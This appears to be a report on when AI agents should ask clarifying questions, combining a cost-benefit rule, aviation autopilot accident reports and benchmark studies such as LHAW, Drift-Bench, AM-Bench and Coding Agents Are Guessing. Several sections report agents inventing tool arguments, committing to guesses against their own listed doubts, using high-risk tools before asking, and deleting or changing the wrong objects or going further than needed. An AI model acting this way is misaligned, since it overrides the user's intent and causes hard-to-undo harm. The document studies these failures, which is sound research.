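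Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if p is above t. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points. In the manager's case, if a question takes 5 minutes and a wrong reading wastes 60, the penalty should be 11 points, and if a wrong reading wastes 600, it should be 119. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty for a wrong answer.

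Unlike "I don't know", a question lets the user reply. If training continues after the reply and scores the final result, asking might raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.95, making it a better choice than guessing. But the model may not learn to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that a model rewarded only for its final answer asked about just 8.7 per cent of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3 per cent when they added rewards for asking at the right time and for obtaining useful replies. The model never asked questions before this stage of training, so the final-answer reward probably had few successful ones to reinforce.

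Rewarding only the final result also reinforces lucky guesses as strongly as well-supported answers. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied visual puzzles, including one where an agent lifts cups to find an object hidden under one of four. If two cups remain, a guess has an even chance of earning the reward. Before each action, the agent wrote down which answers were still possible. When it had too little evidence and had just listed several answers, it still committed to one 3 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle. The puzzles don't involve asking people anything, but the results suggest that an agent with a realistic p may still fail to act on it.

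Human ratings may have a similar effect. People usually compare single replies, and Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question that leaves the task unfinished. They instead had simulated users answer the clarifying question, then judged the question by the model's next reply. Direct answers won ties, which in effect slightly penalizes asking.

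*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question according to how much the exchange raises the model's probability for the user's true goal. Asking nothing earns zero and an exchange that lowers this probability earns a negative reward, so asking nothing is the best choice only if no question would help. The simulated user could reveal details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned the reward with vague ones.

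### Where the assumptions can fail

All these calculations require a list of possible readings. If the agent considers only deletion and archiving, but the manager wanted clearer file names, it divides its probabilities between two wrong readings. Asking "Delete or archive?" may still help, because the manager can reject both. The formula leaves out this benefit because it averages only over the answers that the agent expects. Dong and colleagues used preset actions and questions, so their results don't show how well the method works with an incomplete list. Kobalczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which questions often revealed aspects of a task that nobody had anticipated. The formula may therefore undervalue open questions such as "Is there anything I should leave alone?"

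The agent also needs to know L, which users rarely state, but a rough estimate is often enough. With p at 0.8 and c at 5 minutes, asking is worthwhile for any L above 25 minutes, so the decision is the same whether a mistake would waste 60 minutes or 600. The benefit of asking also changes during the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models it as shrinking with each action that already depends on the missing information. The value of c can change too. Dong and colleagues use the same c for every question, but a manager would probably find the tenth question in an hour more annoying than the first. If the manager has gone home, the agent may have to wait until morning for a reply.

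The simple rule also assumes that the person knows the answer and gives it. If the agent has the right reading with probability r after the reply, asking is worthwhile when (r − p)L > c. With p at 0.85 and L at 60 minutes, a perfect answer saves 9 minutes on average, which is more than the 5 minutes spent asking. If r is only 0.90, the answer saves 3 minutes and the agent should not ask.

People leave out relevant facts even when they know them. Tang and colleagues gave 19 participants notes containing the missing facts and recorded 79 sessions with an agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the participants' replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. When a language model played the user with no special adjustment, the figure was 7 per cent. The participants were reacting to a plan rather than answering direct questions, so these results don't provide a value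 for r, but they are a reason to doubt estimates of the value of asking that come only from simulated users.

### When the person has not decided

The rule treats the intended reading as a fact the manager could report. But the manager may have typed "clean up the old customer files" because the drive was full, without considering whether a former customer's recent letter counts as old. A question then makes the manager decide, and its wording may influence the decision. "Shall I delete them?" and "Shall I move them somewhere safe?" might both get a yes. With no existing intention to match, p could instead be the chance that the manager will be satisfied with the result, but this is harder to estimate, and asking may change it.

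L and c still make sense here. L is the work somebody has to redo if the manager rejects the result, and c now includes the time the manager needs to decide. If deciding takes 15 minutes on top of the original 5, the threshold for a 60-minute loss falls from 0.92 to 0.67. But if the manager would have to decide eventually anyway, those 15 minutes shouldn't count toward c, because the question only brings them forward.

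The agent can also make the decision easier. It could list ten files that are old on one reading but not on the other, and the manager may see last month's letter there and realise it has to stay. Or it could choose an action that is easy to reverse, such as archiving the files. If the manager later wants them gone, this adds 4 minutes of work, whether the manager wanted that from the start or decides on it next week.

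## Accident reports from automation that takes exact targets

Pilots who use an autopilot have to turn their intentions into exact entries, sometimes within seconds and while doing other work. Errors in these entries can be fatal, and accident investigators have reconstructed some of them almost second by second.

### Strasbourg, 20 January 1992

An Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter, flying from Lyon to Strasbourg at night, hit a wooded mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile during its final descent, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. A commission that included the head of the BEA, the French air accident bureau, investigated for nearly two years and presented its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

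The crew had planned a different approach. When the controller warned that it would mean waiting for three departing aircraft, they changed their plan, and the controller gave them headings towards the start of the new approach. On the way the captain prepared the descent. The chart gave a slope of 5.5 per cent, which he converted to an angle of 3.3 degrees. (The exact figure is 3.15, but multiplying the percentage by 0.6, a common rule of thumb, gives 3.3.)

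The autopilot had two modes that suited such a descent. The pilot set an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode, and a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window showed 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with the name of the mode close by. According to the commission, one click of the knob changed the target by 0.1 degrees in the first mode and 100 feet per minute in the second, so 33 clicks produced either value.

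A single button switched between these modes and changed the horizontal mode at the same time. Vertical speed mode came with a mode for flying compass headings, which the controller was asking the crew to fly. Air Inter's procedures required pilots to switch out of vertical speed mode before the final turn, but the captain may have delayed this to make the headings easier to follow. The autopilot almost certainly stayed in vertical speed mode until the crash, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts established by the investigation*.

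The aircraft began descending from 5,000 feet at 18:19:39, at almost the correct distance from the runway. About 20 seconds later it was descending at a steady 3,300 feet per minute. It hit the mountain 58 seconds after the descent began.

### The geometry of the descent

An angle of descent corresponds to different vertical speeds depending on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground:

vertical speed (ft/min) = 101.3 × ground speed (knots) × tan(angle)

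The commission put the correct descent rate at about 800 feet per minute, which is what a 3.3-degree descent requires at 137 knots (one knot is 101.3 feet per minute). The aircraft had not yet slowed to its final approach speed and was doing about 170 knots over the ground, so at that moment a 3.3-degree descent would have required about 990 feet per minute. At 170 knots, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute makes an angle of 10.8 degrees, close to the roughly 11 degrees the investigators found at impact.

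| | Target of 3.3 degrees | Target of 3,300 feet per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent at 170 knots | 990 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Angle of descent at 170 knots | 3.3 degrees | 10.8 degrees |
| Height lost per nautical mile | 350 feet | 1,165 feet |

The aircraft covered about 3 nautical miles between the start of the descent and the point of impact, at 2,620 feet. On a 3.3-degree path, it would have lost about 1,050 feet over that distance and been at 3,950 feet, more than 1,200 feet above the top of the mountain.

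### Why nobody corrected it

The autopilot's feedback loop worked as designed and held the aircraft in a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. A person could see that something was wrong only by comparing this descent with the one the crew wanted.

The pilots had several chances to notice the rapid descent on their instruments. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical speed indicator reached the end of its scale and turned amber. The aircraft fell below the correct path 32 seconds before impact, and 14 seconds later it was about 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance from the beacon. Neither pilot called out the height at that point. The captain noticed that the aircraft was too fast, but he treated this as a speed problem and extended the airbrakes. Both pilots were concentrating on the horizontal path, because the last turn had left them to one side of the approach line. Sixteen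 seconds before impact, the captain said they would have to watch that the aircraft didn't descend. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report infers that he was unaware of the actual rate of descent, since he would otherwise have reacted at once.

The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is dangerously close. France did not require one, and according to the FAA account, Air Inter had rejected early versions because of their many false alarms. Such a system measures height above the ground directly, so it can warn the crew of the danger from a bad target without any information about what the pilot meant to enter.

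### What the investigators could not establish

The best-known explanation is that the crew believed the autopilot was in flight path angle mode. The commission considered this "quite probable". The captain could have forgotten to press the mode button or pressed a nearby button that switched the altitude display between feet and metres.

The commission also rated it "quite probable" that the captain knew vertical speed mode was active but dialled the number he remembered from his briefing without thinking about its units. It rated a fault in the control panel "not very probable" but could not exclude one, partly because a panel on another Air Inter aircraft passed corrupted values to the autopilot eight months after the accident. It could not identify any scenario with certainty.

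If the captain confused the modes or dialled a remembered number when entering the 3.3-degree descent, the mistake was human and the autopilot carried out the entry correctly. If the panel was faulty, the crew may have entered exactly what they meant. It is therefore likely, but not proven, that the autopilot at Strasbourg correctly carried out a wrong entry.

If the likely explanations are right, the aircraft acted on a meaning of "33" that nobody intended, which is close to an interpretation error. But unlike an agent interpreting "old", the autopilot did not have to choose between meanings. A fixed rule determined what the number meant in the active mode, and the crew could have checked the mode at a glance.

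### Clearer displays

In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface*, the Commission of Investigation asked for the window to show its values unambiguously, in the units in use. It also asked for more distinct mode symbols, and for the target to appear on each pilot's main flight display, where the pilot could also see its effect on the aircraft. The Commission noted that the screens gave pilots a detailed map of their horizontal position but no picture of the vertical path, and recommended a study of how to correct this in new aircraft.

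They also criticised the crew's cross-checking, but did not think training alone would solve the problem. They argued that something could always disrupt cross-checking, "whatever the level of training may be".

Airbus later changed the window so that 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300", according to the FAA. Four digits are much harder to mistake for an angle, so the change should help both a pilot who is confused about the mode and one who has dialled a remembered number. It might not have saved this flight, though, because the crew missed an amber warning on the vertical speed indicator for 40 seconds.

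### Cali, 1995

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The critical entry was a single letter that stood for a place.

Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian report, describes how the controller offered the crew a more direct approach than they had expected. They accepted and then had to descend quickly. The captain asked for permission to fly straight to Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, and the controller agreed. The aircraft instead turned left and flew east for about a minute.

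The crew's chart gave "R" as the code for Rozo, but selecting "R" in the flight computer gave them Romeo, a beacon on the same frequency about 150 nautical miles from Rozo, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 757-223 near Buga*.

The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* quotes the official investigators, who listed the different naming conventions of the charts and the computer as a contributing factor. They also listed the computer's removal of all intermediate points from the display when a crew ordered a direct route. Those points might have helped the pilots see where they were.

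The wrong beacon was only part of the cause of the crash. The aircraft turned back to the right while the crew were still trying to work out their position, but the minute spent flying east had already put high ground between it and the runway, and it kept descending. Its ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but left the speedbrakes extended.

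### An autopilot that reused an old target

At Strasbourg and Cali, the automation probably acted on the crew's latest entry. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an incident in which the autopilot changed mode by itself and switched to a target the crew was no longer using.

An A320 was too high as it approached a runway in cloud. The crew selected a descent of 2,600 feet per minute to get down to the correct path. They were still too high at 2,300 feet, so they abandoned the landing and began to climb with the autopilot on. As the aircraft started to level off for the selected altitude of 3,000 feet, they raised the target to 5,000 feet.

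On this aircraft, changing the altitude target during levelling-off makes the autopilot revert to vertical speed mode. It normally adopts the aircraft's current vertical speed, so the flight path stays the same. But when a pilot selects a vertical speed, the system stores it for up to 45 seconds so that pilots can prepare a descent in advance. When the crew set a higher altitude target, the 45 seconds had not run out, so the autopilot used the stored value of minus 2,600 and the aircraft began to descend.

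A triple click sounded and the mode display changed, but the crew took more than 30 seconds from the mode change to realise the aircraft was not responding as they expected. A pilot then pulled back on the sidestick, and the aircraft began climbing again from 1,400 feet above the ground. Had it kept descending at 2,600 feet per minute, it would have reached the ground in another 32 seconds.

This case suggests that software can also play a part in translating a person's intention into a number. The crew had entered both 5,000 feet and minus 2,600 feet per minute, and each entry was right when they made it, but a rule in the software determined which one controlled the aircraft. Because the rule was explicit, engineers could trace the problem to an interaction between two functions that were useful separately, and design changes to prevent it. One change clears the stored value when vertical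 speed mode engages, another clears it when the crew abandon a landing, and a third makes the autopilot use the current vertical speed whenever it reverts. Some Airbus types already had one or more of these changes when the article appeared, and the company planned to extend them to others, including the A320.

### Checking whether a target makes sense

Besides a clearer display, another remedy is a range check that rejects or flags values outside set limits. The check would have to account for height, terrain and the stage of the flight. A fixed limit on vertical speed would not have worked at Strasbourg, because about eight minutes before the crash the same aircraft had been descending safely at 4,800 feet per minute from a greater height.

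The other cases also call for comparisons rather than fixed limits. A flight computer could flag a direct route to a beacon about 150 nautical miles away when the destination is less than half as far. An autopilot could flag a descent when the selected altitude is above the aircraft. Engineers can write such rules because the entries and measurements are in known units and an approach follows a published procedure. The rules would still miss a plausible wrong value, such as a descent of 900 feet per minute when the pilot wanted 700.

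A similar check could stop an agent from deleting an unusually large number of files. It would be less useful for telling which files the office manager meant. In the earlier example, one reading of "old" covered 1,200 files and the other 900, and either number could pass the check.

### Counting mode and data-entry errors

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) contains the largest relevant collection of figures. The working group of officials, researchers and industry representatives advised the FAA on how pilots use autopilots and flight computers. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, and 734 reports voluntarily submitted by American pilots and other aviation staff. It also used data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights.

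The group found errors in using the flight computer in about 60 per cent of the voluntary reports. Most were programming errors, such as failing to enter a change of runway or misspelling a waypoint. In some accidents and incidents, crews had typed a value into the wrong field and the computer had accepted it. In its main text, the group also reports mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26. But a more detailed appendix mentions only two in the accidents and none in the major incidents, so the 27 per cent figure is unreliable.

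None of these percentages is an error rate per flight, because the group chose accidents and incidents that involved the systems it was studying, and voluntary reports cover only the events people chose to report. The accident figures are also uncertain because a mode error is a mismatch between what a pilot intended and what the machine did, and investigators usually cannot reconstruct a crew's intentions with much confidence. They may overlook some mode errors and wrongly infer others.

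The observed flights give a better picture of routine operation. Crews commonly failed to complete the required cross-checks of flight computer entries, usually without any consequence. The group compared cross-checks to seat belts, which make a difference only when something else has gone wrong. Following the procedures didn't fully protect crews from mode confusion. Crews who avoided it tended to go beyond the procedures and anticipate what a mode would do next.

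Instructors often saw pilots confuse the two descent modes during training, and crews generally caught the mistake quickly. From reported incidents, the Strasbourg investigators estimated that the mistake went undetected for some time roughly once in 100,000 flying hours. They did not know how often it occurred in normal service, so the share that crews caught is unknown. If crews made the mistake once in 1,000 hours, they caught 99 per cent of cases, but if they made it once in 50,000 hours, they caught only half. Both rates would produce the same number of undetected mistakes, but they would call for very different judgements of the display.

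### Numbers and spoken instructions on the same flight

Accident reports cannot show whether exact targets are safer than goals stated in words, because they don't compare similar flights that used one or the other. Airline crews routinely use both, since they receive spoken instructions from a controller and enter many of them into the automation as exact targets.

The Strasbourg flight included a misunderstanding of each kind. The controller's first clearance for the approach to runway 05 could have meant either a direct approach or a longer procedure that began by flying away from the airport. The crew were planning another approach altogether. About a minute later the co-pilot told the controller what they intended to do, the controller explained that it would cause a delay, and they agreed on a new plan. The misunderstanding over the "33" came less than eight minutes later, and nobody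 noticed it in time.

One flight is not enough to show that words are safer. The controller could hear the crew's plan and object to it, whereas the autopilot's only information about the plan was the entry itself. But the late change of approach added to the crew's work shortly before the descent, so the misunderstanding in words may have made the mistake with the number more likely.

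## Experiments that remove information from a task

Researchers can easily compare exact and vague instructions for the same task with software agents, which no airline would do with its flights. They take a task that an agent can already do, delete part of the request, and run the agent again with the same tools and grader. Since only the request has changed, they can attribute a large fall in the success rate to the missing information. The grader still checks for what the complete request specified, so an agent that competently carries out a different reading fails. Many of the extra failures are therefore interpretation errors, though an agent that stops because it lacks a file name also counts as failing.

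### How LHAW deletes information

*LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) is the most systematic set of such tasks. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built it at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data for them. They made its 285 incomplete requests, which they call variants, from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use a wide range of online tools, TheAgentCompany gives them office work in a simulated software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro has them repair real programs.

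Pu and colleagues first chose tasks that agents could do. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, they selected tasks on which each of three reference models succeeded at least once in three attempts at the complete request. Complete successes were rare in TheAgentCompany, so they accepted 13 of its tasks on which the models passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average.

A language model then split each request into small pieces of information and sorted them into four types:

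- The goal is what the agent has to produce, such as a spreadsheet with a certain name.
- A constraint is a rule for the work, such as "top 5" or "two decimal places".
- An input is where the data comes from, such as a folder or a database.
- Context is background knowledge, such as which team "the team" is.

The model also rated each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and for how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability). The priority for deletion was

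priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The exact name of an output file might score 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder would score at most 0.5.

These ratings can be wrong. In one variant, the agent no longer learns that it should calculate each employee's total earnings. But the request still names the attendance data and the salary rates, and still calls for a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". Most office workers would guess the rest. So Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each variant and classified it by what happened:

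- If every attempt failed, the variant was outcome-critical.
- If at least one attempt succeeded but the attempts ended differently, it was divergent.
- If every attempt ended in the same successful state, it was benign.
- If every attempt failed in the same way, and a model acting as judge found that the agents had done what the shortened request said, it was a "new task".

Removing information can turn a task into a different one. Deleting the age limits from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. Pu and colleagues discarded such new tasks, in which an agent can do exactly what it was told and still fail the original checks. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The final collection has 121 outcome-critical variants, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

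### Falls and recoveries

Each agent tried every variant three times without help and three times with a tool that let it question a simulated user, a language model that had the complete request. The scores below are pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Complete request | Information removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
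| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% |

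*LHAW* gives Gemini 3 Pro's recovery on MCP-Atlas as 72 per cent in its main results but 77 per cent in a breakdown by type of information. The lower figure is probably right, because it also fits the breakdown by number of deletions and the reported gain per question.

Opus 4.5 solved 7 of the 50 outcome-critical variants on MCP-Atlas without asking and 35 when it could ask. On the other 50, its successes rose from 40 to 43. Nearly all of its 31-point gain therefore came from requests in which the missing detail had blocked success. The average fall in success thus depends on the mix of variants. Pu and colleagues deliberately made half of the MCP-Atlas sample outcome-critical, and the same agent's success rate would have fallen much less if only a tenth had been.

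On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of its runs and rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent and gained nothing, although it had gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas. Sonnet may have asked so rarely because an agent repairing a program can read the code and run tests instead, and it did have the highest score without help.

Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 failed all 31 outcome-critical variants and solved all 69 of the others. This exact split suggests that the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs. If so, its 69 per cent success rate simply reflects the mix of variants in the sample, and part of the rise to 91 per cent may be due to better luck on a second try. Sonnet 4.5 solved 14 of the same 31 variants without asking questions, so a detail that is critical for one agent may not be for another.

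On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its average checkpoint score was 7 points higher in the runs where it could have asked. This suggests how noisy the scores are, so gains of a few points elsewhere in the study, including most of those on TheAgentCompany, are weak evidence that asking helped.

Most agents also failed to recover fully. A model acting as judge looked for faults in their questions. In 68 per cent of Opus 4.5's failed MCP-Atlas runs with questions, it found that the agent had missed an important gap or asked about something it could have found out itself, compared with 39 per cent of all Opus's runs with questions. The judge faulted GPT-5.2's questions in 97 per cent of runs, mainly because the model bundled several together. This standard is harsh, since a busy manager might well prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

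### What each question gained

Pu and colleagues compare agents that ask often with agents that ask rarely by dividing the improvement in success rate by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 0.17 points per question, while GPT-5.2 asked about 480 and gained 0.07.

This is an average, but whether to ask depends on how much the next question would add. Another of their experiments can be used to estimate that. They added a sentence to Sonnet 4.5's instructions describing the person it was working for. The "supervisor" was in a live session, waiting for questions. The "standard" user was doing other work but available. The "busy executive" was not to be disturbed unless a wrong guess would cause a factual failure.

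Sonnet asked the executive 124 questions and the supervisor 266. Its average checkpoint score was 39.3 per cent without questions, 56.0 with the executive and 64.9 with the supervisor. The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 percentage points each, and the 142 additional ones about 0.06. Sonnet also used its questions sensibly, asking the most on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor (0.99 per run) and the least on benign variants with the executive (0.22). So it did consider the burden of asking when somebody described that burden. However, the experiment didn't include a value for the user's time, so it can't show which of the three policies was best.

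### Vague words and missing words

The main LHAW experiments delete information. In a test of Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues also replaced it with vague or generic wording. One original request specified sky-blue header cells with the colour code #87CEEB. Deletion left only an instruction to change the background colour. The vague version used "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version used "an appropriate color".

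| What replaced the detail | Pass@3 | Outcome-critical variants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% | 146 |
| A generic phrase | 27.5% | 151 |
| A vague phrase | 19.2% | 173 |

The agent did worst with the vague version, although "blue" gives it more information than leaving the detail out. Pu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "the file" lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a detail that is missing entirely may be easier to notice. The explanation is plausible, and "old" in the office manager's request may have the same effect. But the result comes from one model and 13 original tasks.

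### Software issues reduced to a summary

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed far more from each request. It used 500 real reports of software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark whose human reviewers had already excluded unclear reports. GPT-4o was told to summarise each report too abstractly for an agent to solve the problem from the summary. On average, the summaries kept less than 9 per cent of the names and other specific entities in the originals.

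The agents worked under three conditions. In the full condition they had the original report, in the hidden condition they had only a summary, and in the interactive condition they had the summary and could interact with a simulated user who had the original. Every model did better in the interactive condition than in the hidden one, by up to 74 per cent in relative terms. A gain of that size would take a model from fixing 20 per cent of the problems to fixing about 35 per cent. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its performance with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

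The simulated user had some information that the original reports lacked, including a list of the files that needed changing. An agent could therefore learn things from the user that were not in the full report, which makes the recovery look slightly better than it was. The agents seldom asked for file locations, however. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so in 9 per cent of cases and fixed 60 per cent of those problems, compared with 38 per cent of the rest, though the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

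These gains come from runs in which the instructions told the agent that the user had hidden details and that it should ask for them. Without such instructions, the models almost never asked. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full report or a summary, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. An ideal agent would ask questions whenever it received a summary and never when it received a full report.

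With neutral instructions, Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44 per cent of the summaries. With strong encouragement to ask, it failed for 18 per cent, and it asked unnecessarily for only 3 per cent of the full reports. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 94 per cent of the summaries but also for 93 per cent of the full reports, so the encouragement only made it ask more often. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The encouragement helped only a model that could already tell a complete report from an incomplete one.

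The better models also differed in when they asked questions. Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked the user about four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. When the instructions required it to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions immediately, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Even when the user told it which files to change, it often still searched the code for them.

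### Invented arguments

Agents act through tools that need specific values, called arguments, such as a place for a weather service or a time for an alarm. A person told to "Set an alarm to wake me up" has to ask when, or guess. A language model can fill in a likely time, and the alarm will accept it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, tested models with a benchmark called Noisy ToolBench. They altered 200 clear requests so that some lacked a key detail, some could refer to several things, some contained a mistake, and some were impossible with the available tools. Models tended to make up missing arguments. When a key detail was missing, GPT-4o asked the right question in 52 per cent of cases under a standard prompt. The reasoning model o3-mini never asked the right question, though it still made the correct call in 16 per cent of cases.

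Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to check, before each call, whether the request supplied everything the tool needed. GPT-4o asked the right question in 90 per cent of cases and o3-mini in 78 per cent. Correct calls rose less, from 48 to 58 per cent for GPT-4o and from 16 to 54 per cent for o3-mini. So GPT-4o often made a wrong call even after asking the right question, and many of those failures were probably execution errors.

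A missing argument is one of the easier gaps to find, because the tool's description lists the arguments. But an archiving tool might need only a set of files and a destination, and an agent asked to archive old files could fill in both without considering what "old" means.

### False premises

Some requests omit no information but rest on a false assumption. One example is the earlier request to free up space by moving a folder to an "archive drive" that was on the same disk. Philosophers of language call this kind of background assumption a presupposition.

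In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced false premises, missing parameters, unclear intentions and ambiguous expressions into tasks that at least two of three models had solved. Some tasks involved operating systems and databases, whose contents an agent can inspect. The others used online services that only return answers to requests.

False premises cut success by an average of 41 per cent in the first group and 34 per cent in the second. Missing parameters cut it by 50 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. In the operating-system and database tasks, letting agents ask questions raised success by about 19 points when parameters were missing, but only about 10 when premises were false. (These two averages exclude GPT-5.2, because *Drift-Bench* gives two different sets of scores for it.) An agent that lacks a value has something specific to ask for,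 but it has to suspect that the user is wrong before it can question a premise.

In the online-service tasks, asking questions made the results worse, and scores fell by 25 points on requests with ambiguous expressions. Bao and colleagues found that agents sometimes stopped following the strict format the services required after switching to conversation. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up. The value-of-information formula has no term for these effects because it assumes that asking a question does not affect the agent's other abilities.

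Bao and colleagues also recorded whether agents used a high-risk tool before asking an effective question. Agents did so in about 70 per cent of cases in the operating-system and database tasks with false premises or missing parameters. This is a measure of how readily agents act rather than of the damage they do, because it counts every such action as unsafe, even one that turned out to be right.

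### Models from the second half of 2026

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to replicating the studies on newer models. It tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, along with GLM-5.3, but not GPT-6 Astra, which was already available. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls. With 48 tasks, seven versions of each request and three attempts at each version, this came to 20,160 runs.

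For each task, the researchers made goals, context (including what LHAW calls inputs) and constraints either ambiguous or missing. They scored separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it respected the intended constraints, and counted a run as successful only if it did both.

| Request | Completed | Respected constraints | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
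| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The drop is at least as large as in the older studies, so newer models still have the problem. Agents without a clear goal usually failed to finish. Agents without a stated constraint finished as often as usual, but none of their completed runs was acceptable. This is partly because Huang and colleagues supplied tools whose use broke the intended rules, and an agent that hasn't been told the rules may have no reason to avoid those tools. But real workplaces also contain things an agent can reach and should leave alone, such as a folder a lawyer is still using.

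Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three areas, which seems to contradict the LHAW result on vague wording. The results probably differ because the wording left agents with different amounts of information. Huang and colleagues' ambiguous requests often had several candidate readings, so an agent could pick the right one by luck, whereas a phrase such as "the file" gives an agent no candidates to choose from.

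Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by assigning each run that contained a question the same agent's average score on the complete request. On this estimate, success rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal is missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when a constraint is missing. Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Those in NullClaw asked in 27 per cent of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 9 to 11 per cent in the other three harnesses.

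Performance on complete requests was a poor predictor of performance on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second of five when requests were complete, but fourth and fifth when information was ambiguous or missing.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues studied software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests, varying how clearly the words identified the action and its target, and how far a mistake would spread. They kept the environment and the correct action the same. Across five agent-model combinations, the agents affected the wrong object or went further than necessary in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which they acted.

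Unclear targets, such as "the old one" where several candidates were old, caused most of the wrong choices. The agents were almost as ready to act when the wording placed the work on a shared or live system, where a mistake would be hard to undo. In the simple rule for asking, this means they responded too little to L, the harm a mistake would do. Ji and colleagues had switched off the confirmation prompts that many users would see, and only one version in 32 was fully explicit, so the percentages describe unsupervised agents with mostly unclear instructions.

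### Users who know every answer

The recoveries in LHAW and Ambig-SWE depend on a user who always has the missing detail. Unlike the office manager, the simulated user in LHAW had instructions that listed what had been removed and included both the complete and shortened requests. For most tasks, it also had to compare the two requests and supply the exact missing values, so even a clumsy question could get the right answer.

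Pu and colleagues also helped the agents by warning them, when providing the tool for asking questions, that the task might be missing critical information. The warning was true of every task in that collection, so an agent that always asked would never have been wrong to suspect a gap. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a better test of whether agents recognize missing information, in which only half of the requests are incomplete and the agent has to tell which ones. HiL-Bench and the timing study by Gulati and colleagues deal more directly with whether and when agents ask.

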